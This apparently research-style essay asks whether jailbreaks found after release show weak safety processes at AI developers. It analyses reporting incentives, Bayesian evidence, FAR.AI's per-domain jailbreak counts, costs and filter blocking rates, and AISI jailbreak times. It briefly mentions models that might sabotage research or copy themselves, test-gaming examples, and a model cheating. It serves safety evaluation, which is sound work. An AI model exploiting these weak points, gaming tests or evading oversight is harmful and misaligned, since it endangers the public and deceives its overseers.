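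None of this shows how hard people were looking. Ozment and Schechter note that vulnerability reports don't record how many people examined the software, how long they spent or how skilled they were. The number of people can matter a great deal. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of security fixes in Mozilla and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

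A slow rate of discovery may also mean only that existing methods have found most of what they can. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The flaw was therefore in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and people searched for two more decades without finding it.

Growth models are even harder to apply to AI safeguards. Ozment and Schechter had years of data on old code that changed slowly. AI developers may replace a model within a few months, which leaves little time to fit a curve. A new method of attack could also make the discovery rate jump, even when the curve indicated that few weaknesses were left.

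### Findings that nobody reports

Outsiders can count only the weaknesses that somebody reveals. The number of public findings therefore depends on one more quantity:

public findings = weaknesses present × share found × share made public

A study of medication errors shows how misleading the last term can be. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and found higher detected error rates in those whose members gave better ratings to their nurse manager and their unit. She had expected better-led units to have fewer errors. The association between ratings and detected errors became slightly stronger when she adjusted for how ill the patients were.

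Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. When errors have serious consequences, willingness to report may affect the rate more. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes a nurse in a punitive unit who was "made to feel like a two-year-old" after a mistake. In more open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson's result means that ranking the units by recorded errors could have put them in the wrong order. It doesn't prove that the better-led units were safer, and eight units is a small sample.

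AI developers face a similar problem. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. A developer that never invited AISI to test its models, or never published the results, would have fewer publicly reported jailbreaks. Drug regulators are wary of voluntary reports for a related reason. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises companies not to use rates of spontaneous reports to classify how common a side effect is.

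In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave described several obstacles to reporting jailbreaks, including that there is often nowhere to send them. Among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete reporting route, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

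Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback buttons and forms inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the premise because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's forms and found no way to report a method of attack, only a single bad answer. Even if repairs are slow, Google could use disclosure reports to learn how many weaknesses outsiders are finding.

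Programmes that do exist may require secrecy. A researcher who wants to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to OpenAI or Anthropic has to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. Researchers can't be sure that these agreements allow them to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

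Developers have a good reason for some confidentiality. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the company can fix it, criminals can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to confidentiality agreements that continue after the repair. In conventional software security, researchers used to wait a few months for a fix and then publish. A repaired jailbreak may still work on another developer's model. That would justify keeping the text of the attack secret, but not the number of findings, their severity or how long the repairs took.

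Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, though it doesn't pay researchers. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the American government intervened over Fable 5, rather than to a difference in risk.

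Severity grades can also keep a finding out of the count. Developers often grade submissions themselves against criteria that researchers can't see, and a jailbreak that gets the top grade from one company may hardly matter to another. Companies like to advertise how well their models resist outside testers, so they have an incentive to grade low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may even prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a record of known risks could help someone sue them for negligence, but they give no evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason. Both work with people who look for jailbreaks and would benefit from better reporting channels, but their account of the secrecy agreements quotes the companies' own terms.

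They propose an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreaks, grade them consistently, coordinate repairs and publish statistics for each model. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. A clearing house would make silence less of a problem, but its statistics would still lack a denominator unless researchers recorded how long they had searched. People who searched and found nothing would have little reason to submit anything.

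Until such records exist, a small number of public findings can mean strong safeguards, little testing or silence. Each of the developers in this example has two public findings:

| | Weaknesses present | Share found | Share made public | Public findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 2 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Little testing | 20 | 10% | 100% | 2 |
| Silence | 20 | 100% | 10% | 2 |

An auditor could use testing logs to identify the developer that did little testing, and reports received under secrecy agreements to identify the silent one. The public cannot tell the three developers apart because it can see neither the logs nor the reports.

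## The argument from easy findings to a weak process

When outsiders break a new model with a well-known method, many people conclude that the developer did its safety work badly. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The weakness was findable before release with known methods and at modest cost.
2. A competent process would have looked for it.
3. Having found it, a competent process would have fixed it or recorded a reason not to.
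4. So its presence at release is evidence of a weak process.

Government agencies already reason this way about ordinary software. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, issued jointly with the FBI in 2025, calls buffer overflows, an old and well-understood type of memory error, "unforgivable defects" and urges manufacturers to prevent them with proven methods. Christey took an unforgivable flaw as a sign that its developer had neither paid attention to security nor tested for it.

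Easy findings make a weak process more likely but don't prove one, since a competent developer will sometimes let an easy weakness through. How much more likely depends on how well each step of the argument can be defended against objections.

### Attacks published after release

No developer could have tested for an attack invented after release, but an attack that is only partly new is harder to judge. Christey proposed rating a flaw's novelty on a four-point scale, from types in every "top ten" list to a brand-new class. He rated the attack's complexity separately, from the textbook version to compound and malformed inputs, and suggested that complexity could reflect how much testing the developer had done. By this reasoning, if the plainest version of an old jailbreak works on a model, the model was probably never tested against it. A model that fails only against an elaborate variant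 probably has some defence against the simple ones, so its failure is more forgivable.

Christey also described seven phases that software products tend to go through as people find their flaws. People first find obvious flaws in the main features. They then find incomplete fixes, where a rushed patch protects one input but leaves closely related ones open, followed by variants that get past simple filters. Flaws that take an expert a long time to find come last. He added that a badly made product with early-phase flaws is likely to have later-phase ones too, so an easy finding is a reason to expect ones that are harder to find.

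Even a successful jailbreak prompt written after release can be evidence of a weak safety process. If it is a slight rewording of a jailbreak that the developer had already patched, the developer blocked one prompt without fixing the underlying weakness.

### Limited coverage

A developer may have tested hard and still not tried the attack that worked. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, says that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". Every team has to leave some attacks untested, and once an outsider finds one that works, it will seem obvious that the team should have tried it.

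However, competent testers choose what to leave out. They should start with known attacks on the most dangerous uses, which are easy to try and dangerous to miss. In *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?* (2005), software security specialist Gary McGraw made a similar point about conventional software, calling tests aimed at a system's riskiest parts "far superior" to more random ones. Microsoft's team also learned that breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients, which involves mathematical work on the model's internals, so testers should try simple attacks early.

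The subject of the finding matters too. Timm and colleagues observe that developers have put most of their safeguard effort into biological weapons and hacking. Limited coverage is therefore a poor excuse for an easy weakness in either area, though it is more reasonable for a subject that the developer had sensibly ranked low.

Random testing alone might have shown a developer where its safeguards were weakest. On the two models that they jailbroke, Timm and colleagues compared the success of randomly assembled attacks with that of attacks chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Both methods ranked the ten combinations of model and subject in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some agreement was to be expected, because both sets of attacks used the same 67 components. The expert mostly achieved higher success rates at the same weak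 points.

### Accepted trade-offs

A developer may find a weakness and decide to leave it, because the filter that would stop the attack would also block students, doctors and security engineers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between security risk and over-restriction.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A new filter would stop 90 of the attacks but also block 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000, which is about 111 for every attack stopped. Blocking that many might be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent a rude joke.

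The argument already allows for a deliberate decision not to fix a weakness, since its premise is that a competent developer would either fix it or record a reason not to. But to weigh the trade-off, the developer has to measure how many attacks the fix would stop and how many harmless requests it would block. A developer that measured neither didn't make a trade-off, even if it later describes its inaction as one. The trade-off is also a weaker excuse if competitors' models withstand the same attack without refusing many more harmless requests.

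Sometimes a developer may have no fix to apply. In 2025 FAR.AI wrote, in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, that there were "still no technical solutions to many of the problems we find". In July 2026 its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that every weakness it had found belonged to a known class of attack with existing defences, and concluded: "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. The leaderboard's conclusion is compatible with the 2025 statement because the leaderboard covers only attacks written in advance and excludes those that adapt to the target model's answers, which can be much harder to stop. A developer's claim that it had no fix is therefore more believable for an adaptive attack than for a copied prompt.

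Security agencies disagree about how far difficulty excuses a developer. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, forgives flaws that only a change of programming language would prevent, while CISA and the FBI say that using memory-unsafe languages poses an unacceptable risk. If only expensive retraining would remove a weakness in an AI model, an auditor following the British approach might forgive the developer for releasing the model, while one following the American approach would ask why the developer hadn't planned for the retraining.

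### Changes just before release

A weakness can also be present at release even if the testers did their job well. The developer may test one version thoroughly and then retrain the model, loosen a filter that was annoying customers, or change a setting on the last day, so the version it releases is not the one it tested.

Although this defends the testers well, it does little to defend the developer, because controlling late changes is part of the process. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* recommends repeating red-teaming in cycles, especially after a structural revision. A full repeat might delay the release by weeks, but a developer that has saved its earlier attacks can rerun them automatically. If it didn't rerun them, the finding points to a fault in how it manages releases.

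A late change can be reasonable if it fixes a worse vulnerability. In that case the developer should have written down why the change couldn't wait and retested the model as soon as possible afterwards.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' theorem can show how strongly a finding supports the conclusion. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI developers. Here, a process is "weak" if the developer often releases models with known, easily found weaknesses that nobody decided to accept, and "strong" if this seldom happens. Real processes fall anywhere between the two.

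Suppose there is a 30% chance, before any outside test, that a developer's process is weak. Suppose also that a good test has an 80% chance of producing an easy finding if the process is weak and a 5% chance if it is strong. Of 1,000 such developers, 300 have weak processes, and the test produces easy findings for 240 of them and for 35 of the 700 with strong processes. A developer with an easy finding has a 240 in 275 chance of having a weak process, or about 87%. Of the 725 developers without one, 60 have weak processes, or about 8%.

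The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under the other, here 0.8/0.05, or 16. Multiplying the initial odds of 3 to 7 by 16 gives 48 to 7, a probability of 87%.

| Illustrative test | Chance of a finding if the process is weak | Chance of a finding if it is strong | Chance of a weak process after a finding | Chance of a weak process after a clean result |
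|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test for easy weaknesses | 0.8 | 0.05 | 87% | 8% |
| Poor test for easy weaknesses | 0.3 | 0.05 | 72% | 24% |
| Hard attack that beats nearly everyone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% | 18% |

If a hard attack succeeds, the chance of a weak process rises only from 30% to about 33%, because the attack would probably have succeeded against a strong process too. AISI's red team is close to this case. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the team had broken every model it had tried, so breaking one more is very weak evidence about that model's developer. The time the team needed to break it is more informative.

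The most doubtful number in the example is the 0.05 chance of an easy finding under a strong process. All the objections above are reasons to raise it, since careful developers also run out of testing time, accept trade-offs and make late changes. If the chance were 0.2, the 87% would fall to 63%, and if it were 0.4, to 46%.

The history of software gives some reason to worry about this number. The NCSC cites research suggesting that the average number of bugs for a given amount of code has not fallen in 20 years, and says most of the 13 unforgivable flaws on Christey's 2007 list still exist in some form. Weak processes may be common, in which case the 30% starting figure is too low. Or good developers may let easy flaws through fairly often, in which case 0.05 is too low. CISA and the NCSC write as if the first explanation is right, but the survival of the flaws fits either.

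The number of people who tried also matters, especially on the day a famous model is released. Suppose 20 teams each run the good test, and the public hears only that at least one succeeded. If the teams' chances were independent, at least one would succeed against a strong process 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20), and against a weak one almost always. The news would then raise the chance of a weak process only from 30% to about 40%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because all 20 teams will fail if the model has no easy weakness. If every team would get the same result, the chance of a weak process would still be 87%, as it is with one team. A release-day jailbreak falls somewhere between these two cases, and nobody can say where without knowing how many people tried and what they tried.

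Counting several findings on one model requires similar care. Two independent easy findings would each multiply the odds by 16, but prompts that work for the same reason should count as a single finding.

### McGraw's "badness-ometer"

Penetration testing, the authorised attempt to break into a computer system, is the closest relative of red-teaming in conventional security. McGraw called it a "badness-ometer" and wrote in *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, an article for the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, that its readings run from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". A system that fails simple tests is in bad shape, but the owner of one that passes learns nothing about its security beyond those results.

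In the mailing-list thread *ddj*, the security consultant Nash (2006) objected that good testers keep up with the latest attacks and so cover much of what real attackers would try. He added that tests can support limited positive claims, for example that an application is "not subject to known, automatic attacks". In reply, McGraw (2006) agreed with most of this but repeated that penetration testing can't show "how good your security is, only how bad it is".

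Similarly, a model that fails FAR.AI's minimum standard is poorly defended, but one that meets it may still be insecure.

The illustrative numbers only partly support McGraw. With the poor test, a finding raises the chance of a weak process from 30% to 72%, but a clean result lowers it only to 24%, which is close to McGraw's "Who Knows". With the good test, a clean result lowers it to 8%, so it is useful evidence about the developer.

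The difference comes from the test's sensitivity, which here means the probability s that the test produces a finding if the process is weak. Let f be the probability of a finding if the process is strong. Then

a finding multiplies the odds of a weak process by s / f

a clean result divides them by (1 − f) / (1 − s)

These factors are 16 and 4.75 for the good test, and 6 and about 1.4 for the poor one. The two factors are equal when s = 1 − f, so if f is 0.05, a test would need a sensitivity of 0.95 for good news to count as much as bad news. Few tests are likely to be that good, so McGraw's asymmetry is common, though it doesn't hold for every test.

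When an attack beats nearly everyone, its failure can even be stronger evidence of a good process than its success is of a weak one. In the example of the hard attack, a success multiplies the odds of a weak process by only 1.125, while a failure halves them.

McGraw's claim fits best when a test is less thorough and so misses more weaknesses at both weak and strong developers. Suppose a short version of the good test is three-eighths as likely to produce a finding at either kind of developer, which gives a probability of 0.3 at a weak one and about 0.019 at a strong one. A finding still raises the chance of a weak process to 87%, because the ratio hasn't changed, but a clean result now lowers it only to 23%. Shortening the test has made a clean result much less informative without weakening the evidence from a finding. The poor test in the table is worse, because it misses more weaknesses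 at weak developers than the good test does but is just as likely to produce a finding at a strong one. False alarms could have that effect.

FAR.AI's automated grader errs mostly by missing successful attacks, as McGraw's metaphor implies. When Timm and colleagues checked it against 600 answers labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. A false universal jailbreak is very unlikely at that rate, since the grader would have to wrongly flag answers to more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. But it could easily miss a real one. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score above 75%. They can't have been spread quite so evenly, because FAR.AI recorded universal jailbreaks on biology for one model even though the grader missed a third of the successes in that domain.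 Still, the misses make a clean result on the leaderboard weaker evidence than a recorded jailbreak.

A weak developer can also prepare for a public test without improving much else, which lowers the test's sensitivity. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) says that publication often contaminates AI benchmarks. It compares today's interest in AI red-teaming to the state of software security in 1998 and recommends managing risk through good assurance processes.

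McGraw's original criticism was narrower than his slogan. Princeton CITP's *Software Security*, an excerpt from his 2006 book, is about ready-made tests that treat a program as a sealed box and can't reach most of its flaws. Passing such tests proves little because they have low sensitivity. McGraw preferred tests based on a risk analysis, which implies that some tests are more sensitive than others. He saw one good use for ready-made tests, checking software bought from someone else, because they set "a reasonably low bar to hold vendors to". Most people who judge an AI developer from outside are in that buyer's position.

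His claim about the security of the product is better supported than his claim about the quality of the process. Even if the chance that the process is weak is only 8%, the chance that the model is insecure can be higher. A developer can do everything that its competitors know how to do and still have its safeguards broken by experts within hours, as OpenAI did when AISI tested GPT-5.6.

### Did not look, missed it, or knew and shipped

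Even if the evidence does point to a weak process, the developer can't tell from the finding alone what to repair. The developer may not have looked for the weakness, may have looked and missed it, or may have known about it and released the model anyway.

Timm and colleagues' comparison of two SpaceXAI models shows how little an outsider can tell about a developer's safety process from red-team findings. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert found about as many for the newer model as for the older one, or more. The company may have tested only biology before the new release, or tested all five domains with methods that worked well only for biology. Or it may have known about all the weaknesses and given priority to the one it considered most dangerous. All three explanations fit the published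 results, but each calls for a different fix.

Records made before the release could distinguish them:

| Diagnosis | What the developer's records would contain | What probably needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did not look | No attack of this kind in the test plan or the logs | The threat model, the test plan or the testing budget |
| Looked and missed | Logged attacks of this kind on the released version, all marked as failures | The attacks, the grader or the number of attempts |
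| Knew and shipped | A confirmed finding, dated before release, with or without a decision about it | The decision, or nothing if the reasons were good |

A developer needs a record of the tests that found nothing, as well as its findings, to show that it looked. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to set minimum coverage before they start and to name the categories of threat they didn't test, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings". The logs also have to identify the exact version tested, including its filters and settings. Otherwise a developer could change the model on the last day, present logs from the old version, and appear to have missed a flaw in testing when nobody had tested the released version.

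If the logs show that the developer tried the attack, an auditor can run it again on a stored copy of the released system. Suppose the attack works 5% of the time and the developer's testers tried it ten times. They had a 60% chance of seeing no successes, so the problem was too few attempts. If the stored answers include successes that the grader marked as refusals, the grader was at fault.

Safety results from before and after a developer adds safeguards would be another useful record, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls on developers to publish both for each model. The earlier results indicate how much danger the developer knew it had to contain, and the later ones indicate how well it believed its safeguards worked. If a developer reported that a known attack almost never worked after mitigation, and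 outsiders then made the same attack work almost every time, either the developer's measurement was wrong or the released system was different from the one tested. If the developer reported a high success rate after mitigation, it knew that its safeguards did not reliably stop the attack.

A developer that knew about the weakness and shipped the model may have behaved better or worse than one that missed it. Its records should show who made the decision and when, how severe they thought the weakness was, how much a fix would have cost, how much delay and how many false refusals it would have caused, and which other safeguards they were relying on. If the reasons were sound, the finding isn't evidence of a weak process, because a competent process either fixes a weakness or records a reason not to. If the testers confirmed the finding but there is no recorded decision, the failure was the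 managers'. Auditors should check the dates, because an explanation written only after the jailbreak became public can't settle the matter.

### Risks that jailbreaks do not test

Easy jailbreaks are evidence about a developer's safeguards against misuse, which are only part of its safety work.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. It describes three risks that testing before release does little to reduce. Someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Employees could misuse a model before anyone outside the company has access to it. A model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, and might sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere while the developer is still training it or using it internally. METR considers testing before release probably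 necessary to prevent outsiders from misusing a model, but it also wants developers to test earlier, secure the weights and monitor internal use.

Resistance to jailbreaks offers almost no protection against theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitors and can train it to stop refusing. Whether a thief could get the weights depends on the developer's computer security, which no one can assess by sending prompts to a chatbot.

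Jailbreaks also reveal little about a model's goals. In a jailbreak, the user wants something harmful and the model goes along with it. A model with misaligned goals might refuse every dangerous request in a red-teamer's test and still do something harmful that no user wanted. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that an AI system's behaviour in testing is not a reliable guide to its behaviour afterwards. In one of his examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that people watching thought it had succeeded. In another, simulated organisms evolved to recognise the environment in which a researcher measured how fast they reproduced, and stopped reproducing there but not elsewhere.

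FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* reported concerns about the model cheating. Better defences against jailbreaks wouldn't necessarily have made it more honest.

Poor work on misuse safeguards could still be a sign of poor work elsewhere, because the same executives set the deadlines and budgets for all of a company's safety teams. But the link may be weak, since building filters and protecting model weights from theft are done by different people with different skills, and a company could neglect one and do the other well. In terms of the illustrative example, an easy jailbreak might be 16 times as likely if the process behind the misuse safeguards is weak, but hardly more likely if the process behind the theft protection is weak.

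## How findings compare with what is known of developers' safety work

The argument from easy findings depends on careless developers releasing models with easily found weaknesses more often than careful ones do. Checking this requires separate measurements of how easily outsiders break each developer's models and how well the developer did its safety work beforehand. Several groups have tested how easily a handful of companies' models can be broken. Evidence about the quality of the safety work is thinner and consists mostly of companies' own safety reports, grades from an expert panel and the impressions of testers who have worked with those companies.

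### FAR.AI's test of four developers

FAR.AI's July 2026 test is the most useful public comparison, because Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,000 random and 500 expert-built attacks against a flagship model from each of four companies. The attacks contained harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

To save money, the researchers dropped weak attacks early. An attack had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24, before they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set. Half the requests were technical questions that would be dangerous to answer whatever the reason for asking, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

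| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |

The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in this test either, so one lucky release can't explain the two companies' results.

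The weaknesses in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were common enough for their developers to find. At the rates in the table, a developer that tried 47 random attacks on Grok, or 165 on Gemini, would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak. An expert would have needed few attempts to find an attack that worked on Grok, since 77% of the hand-built attacks succeeded in at least one domain. These figures assume a toolkit like FAR.AI's, but most of its components came from public sources.

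Grok gave some harmful answers without any attack. Timm and colleagues also put each of the 360 requests to each model ten times in plain words. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, seven of which were about radiological and nuclear threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 did so for none. When the researchers asked Grok to classify the same 360 requests, it rated as harmful, or refused to rate, all but one. A different view of what is dangerous therefore can't explain its answers. SpaceXAI could have found this weakness before release by asking the model direct questions and reading the replies.

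Three automated graders scored each answer. An attack counted as successful only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful content on a checklist. This grading system missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall, ranging from 11.4% in cyber to 33.3% in biology. The false alarm rate was 2.3% overall and highest in chemistry, at 7.6%.

Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the error rates were similar across models. But they could compare the rate of missed successes only for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). Their human reviewers also read 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and finally classified none as a successful attack, so those samples contained no successes for the graders to miss. The graders could still have missed a few successes on the stronger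 models, but they are very unlikely to have missed hundreds.

The reviewers rechecked only the answers on which people and graders had disagreed. This could lower the number of recorded errors but not raise it, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

The researchers note that, besides leaving out adaptive attacks, they tested models only in ordinary chat, not as agents with tools, and judged whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. They also report that the specialists who reviewed the technical requests disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with industrial and educational uses. These limits are unlikely to reverse a result of hundreds against zero, but the zero applies to only one kind of attack.

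### Average spending and the modelled attacker

FAR.AI published two kinds of price that are easy to confuse. The headline figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the average spent per jailbreak found. They imply total search costs of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Most of the nearly fivefold gap between the averages therefore comes from the larger number of jailbreaks found in Grok rather than from the difference in total cost.

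The other figures come from FAR.AI's formula for the cost of finding a first universal jailbreak, applied to one domain at a time:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more than $14,200 in every domain. That figure is a statistical lower limit for cases where the search found nothing, so a jailbreak may not be available at that price.

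The choice of measure can change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyber Grok's weakest domain and gives $24 as the price of breaking it there. That figure appears to be average spending. For the modelled attacker, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The two measures may differ because many of the successful cyber attacks were variations on a few ideas, which lowers the average but not the modelled cost. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain, which is misleading because the technical report records no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

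### Biology in Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

The differences between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 are the best clue to xAI's safety process. Expert-built biology jailbreaks fell from ten to none, while results in the other four domains stayed level or got worse. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

If the ten attacks were independent, chance is a poor explanation for why they all worked only on the older model. If the two models were equally vulnerable, that would happen about one time in a thousand (1/2¹⁰). But if the ten were variations on one idea, they amount to little more than a single observation, and SpaceXAI might have stopped them all with one fix.

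A repair aimed at biology fits the results better than a general improvement in Grok's safeguards, which should have reduced the numbers in other domains too. Those numbers stayed level or rose. A general improvement could still have removed the ten, because the graders missed so many successes in biology that a slightly more cautious model might have pushed all ten below the 75% threshold.

The companies' filters point the same way. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's service blocked a plain request before the model began to answer. These are the rates for the technical requests:

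| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 80.6% | 97.2% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Chemical | 38.9% | 2.8% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8% | 0% | 100% | 19.9% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80.6% |

Google and SpaceXAI blocked most biology requests and no cyber ones, and random search found no universal biology jailbreaks on either company's model. This suggests both companies knew how to build an effective filter and applied it mainly to biology. Timm and colleagues published blocking rates only for the four newest models, so the table doesn't show whether SpaceXAI strengthened its biology filter between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5.

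However, early blocking can't fully explain strong safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in chemistry and explosives, although OpenAI's service blocked few of the plain requests in those domains. Its other safeguards must have stopped most of the attacks. SpaceXAI's service blocked more than a third of plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest domain in which the modelled attacker could break Grok. A filter that detects a plain request may miss the same request when it is disguised.

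Targeted fixing can be part of a good process, since a developer that considers biological weapons the worst danger should deal with them first. But SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 with hundreds of universal jailbreaks in other domains that could also lead to mass casualties. It either hadn't tested those domains properly or had accepted a great deal of risk in them. The biology result makes it harder to believe that no defence was available, though a filter for cyber requests would probably have blocked more legitimate work than one for biology.

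### The AI Security Institute's jailbreak times

AISI is better placed than FAR.AI to connect findings with process, because it has worked with leading developers to find and repair weaknesses in their safeguards. Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

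AISI's testers jailbroke two models, released six months apart, for biological misuse. One took them 10 minutes and the other took seven hours, because it required a new universal jailbreak rather than a known attack. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so their success rates would not have shown the difference in time. Only the 10-minute jailbreak was an easy finding, and the developer could have tested for it.

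The same company can look strong or weak depending on the domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. When the team compared recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. In these examples, jailbreak time varied thirtyfold between domains and tenfold between companies. A jailbreak time is therefore a poor summary of a company's safety work unless it is reported with the domain.

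AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort and money companies put into building and testing defences, and says that companies also choose which systems get the most advanced safeguards. Its account is the strongest available support for treating red-team findings as evidence about a developer's safety process, because its staff have seen some of the work behind the safeguards. AISI is not entirely detached, though, because its reports helped to improve several of the systems.

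AISI also examined whether models become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan. More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was about 0.31 (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

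This makes intelligence an unlikely explanation for a fortyfold difference in jailbreak times. It doesn't show that effort explains the difference, though, because AISI published no measure of effort. The remaining 90% of the variation could also reflect product decisions, settings or the particular attacks in the competition. In addition, the competition involved attacks on AI agents, while the jailbreak times came from AISI's own experts seeking dangerous information. AISI didn't name the companies whose models it timed, so outsiders can't compare the times with what those companies have published about their safety work.

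AISI's work in 2026 does not suggest that any developer has escaped the pattern. In February, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In the summer, its experts broke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Sol. FAR.AI's result is more relevant to judging a developer's basic safety work, because it measures whether the developer dealt with known methods rather than whether its safeguards could resist experts.

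AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also compares developers. In 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. That result is little help in judging how strong Kimi K3's safeguards are, because AISI's data show only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its safeguards.

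### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, has graded AI developers' safety practices since 2024 through a panel of outside experts. Its grades are a rough measure of process that doesn't depend on FAR.AI's attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report the grades for risk assessment in FLI's Summer 2026 index, which appear here beside FAR.AI's results:

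| Developer | FLI grade for risk assessment | Universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test (random and expert-built) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 0 |
| Google | C+ | 249 |
| Meta | D+ | Not tested |
| SpaceXAI | D− | 448 |

SpaceXAI has both the lowest grade and the most jailbreaks, as one would expect if findings reflected process. Google doesn't fit this pattern, because its grade is the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's but its model was far easier to break.

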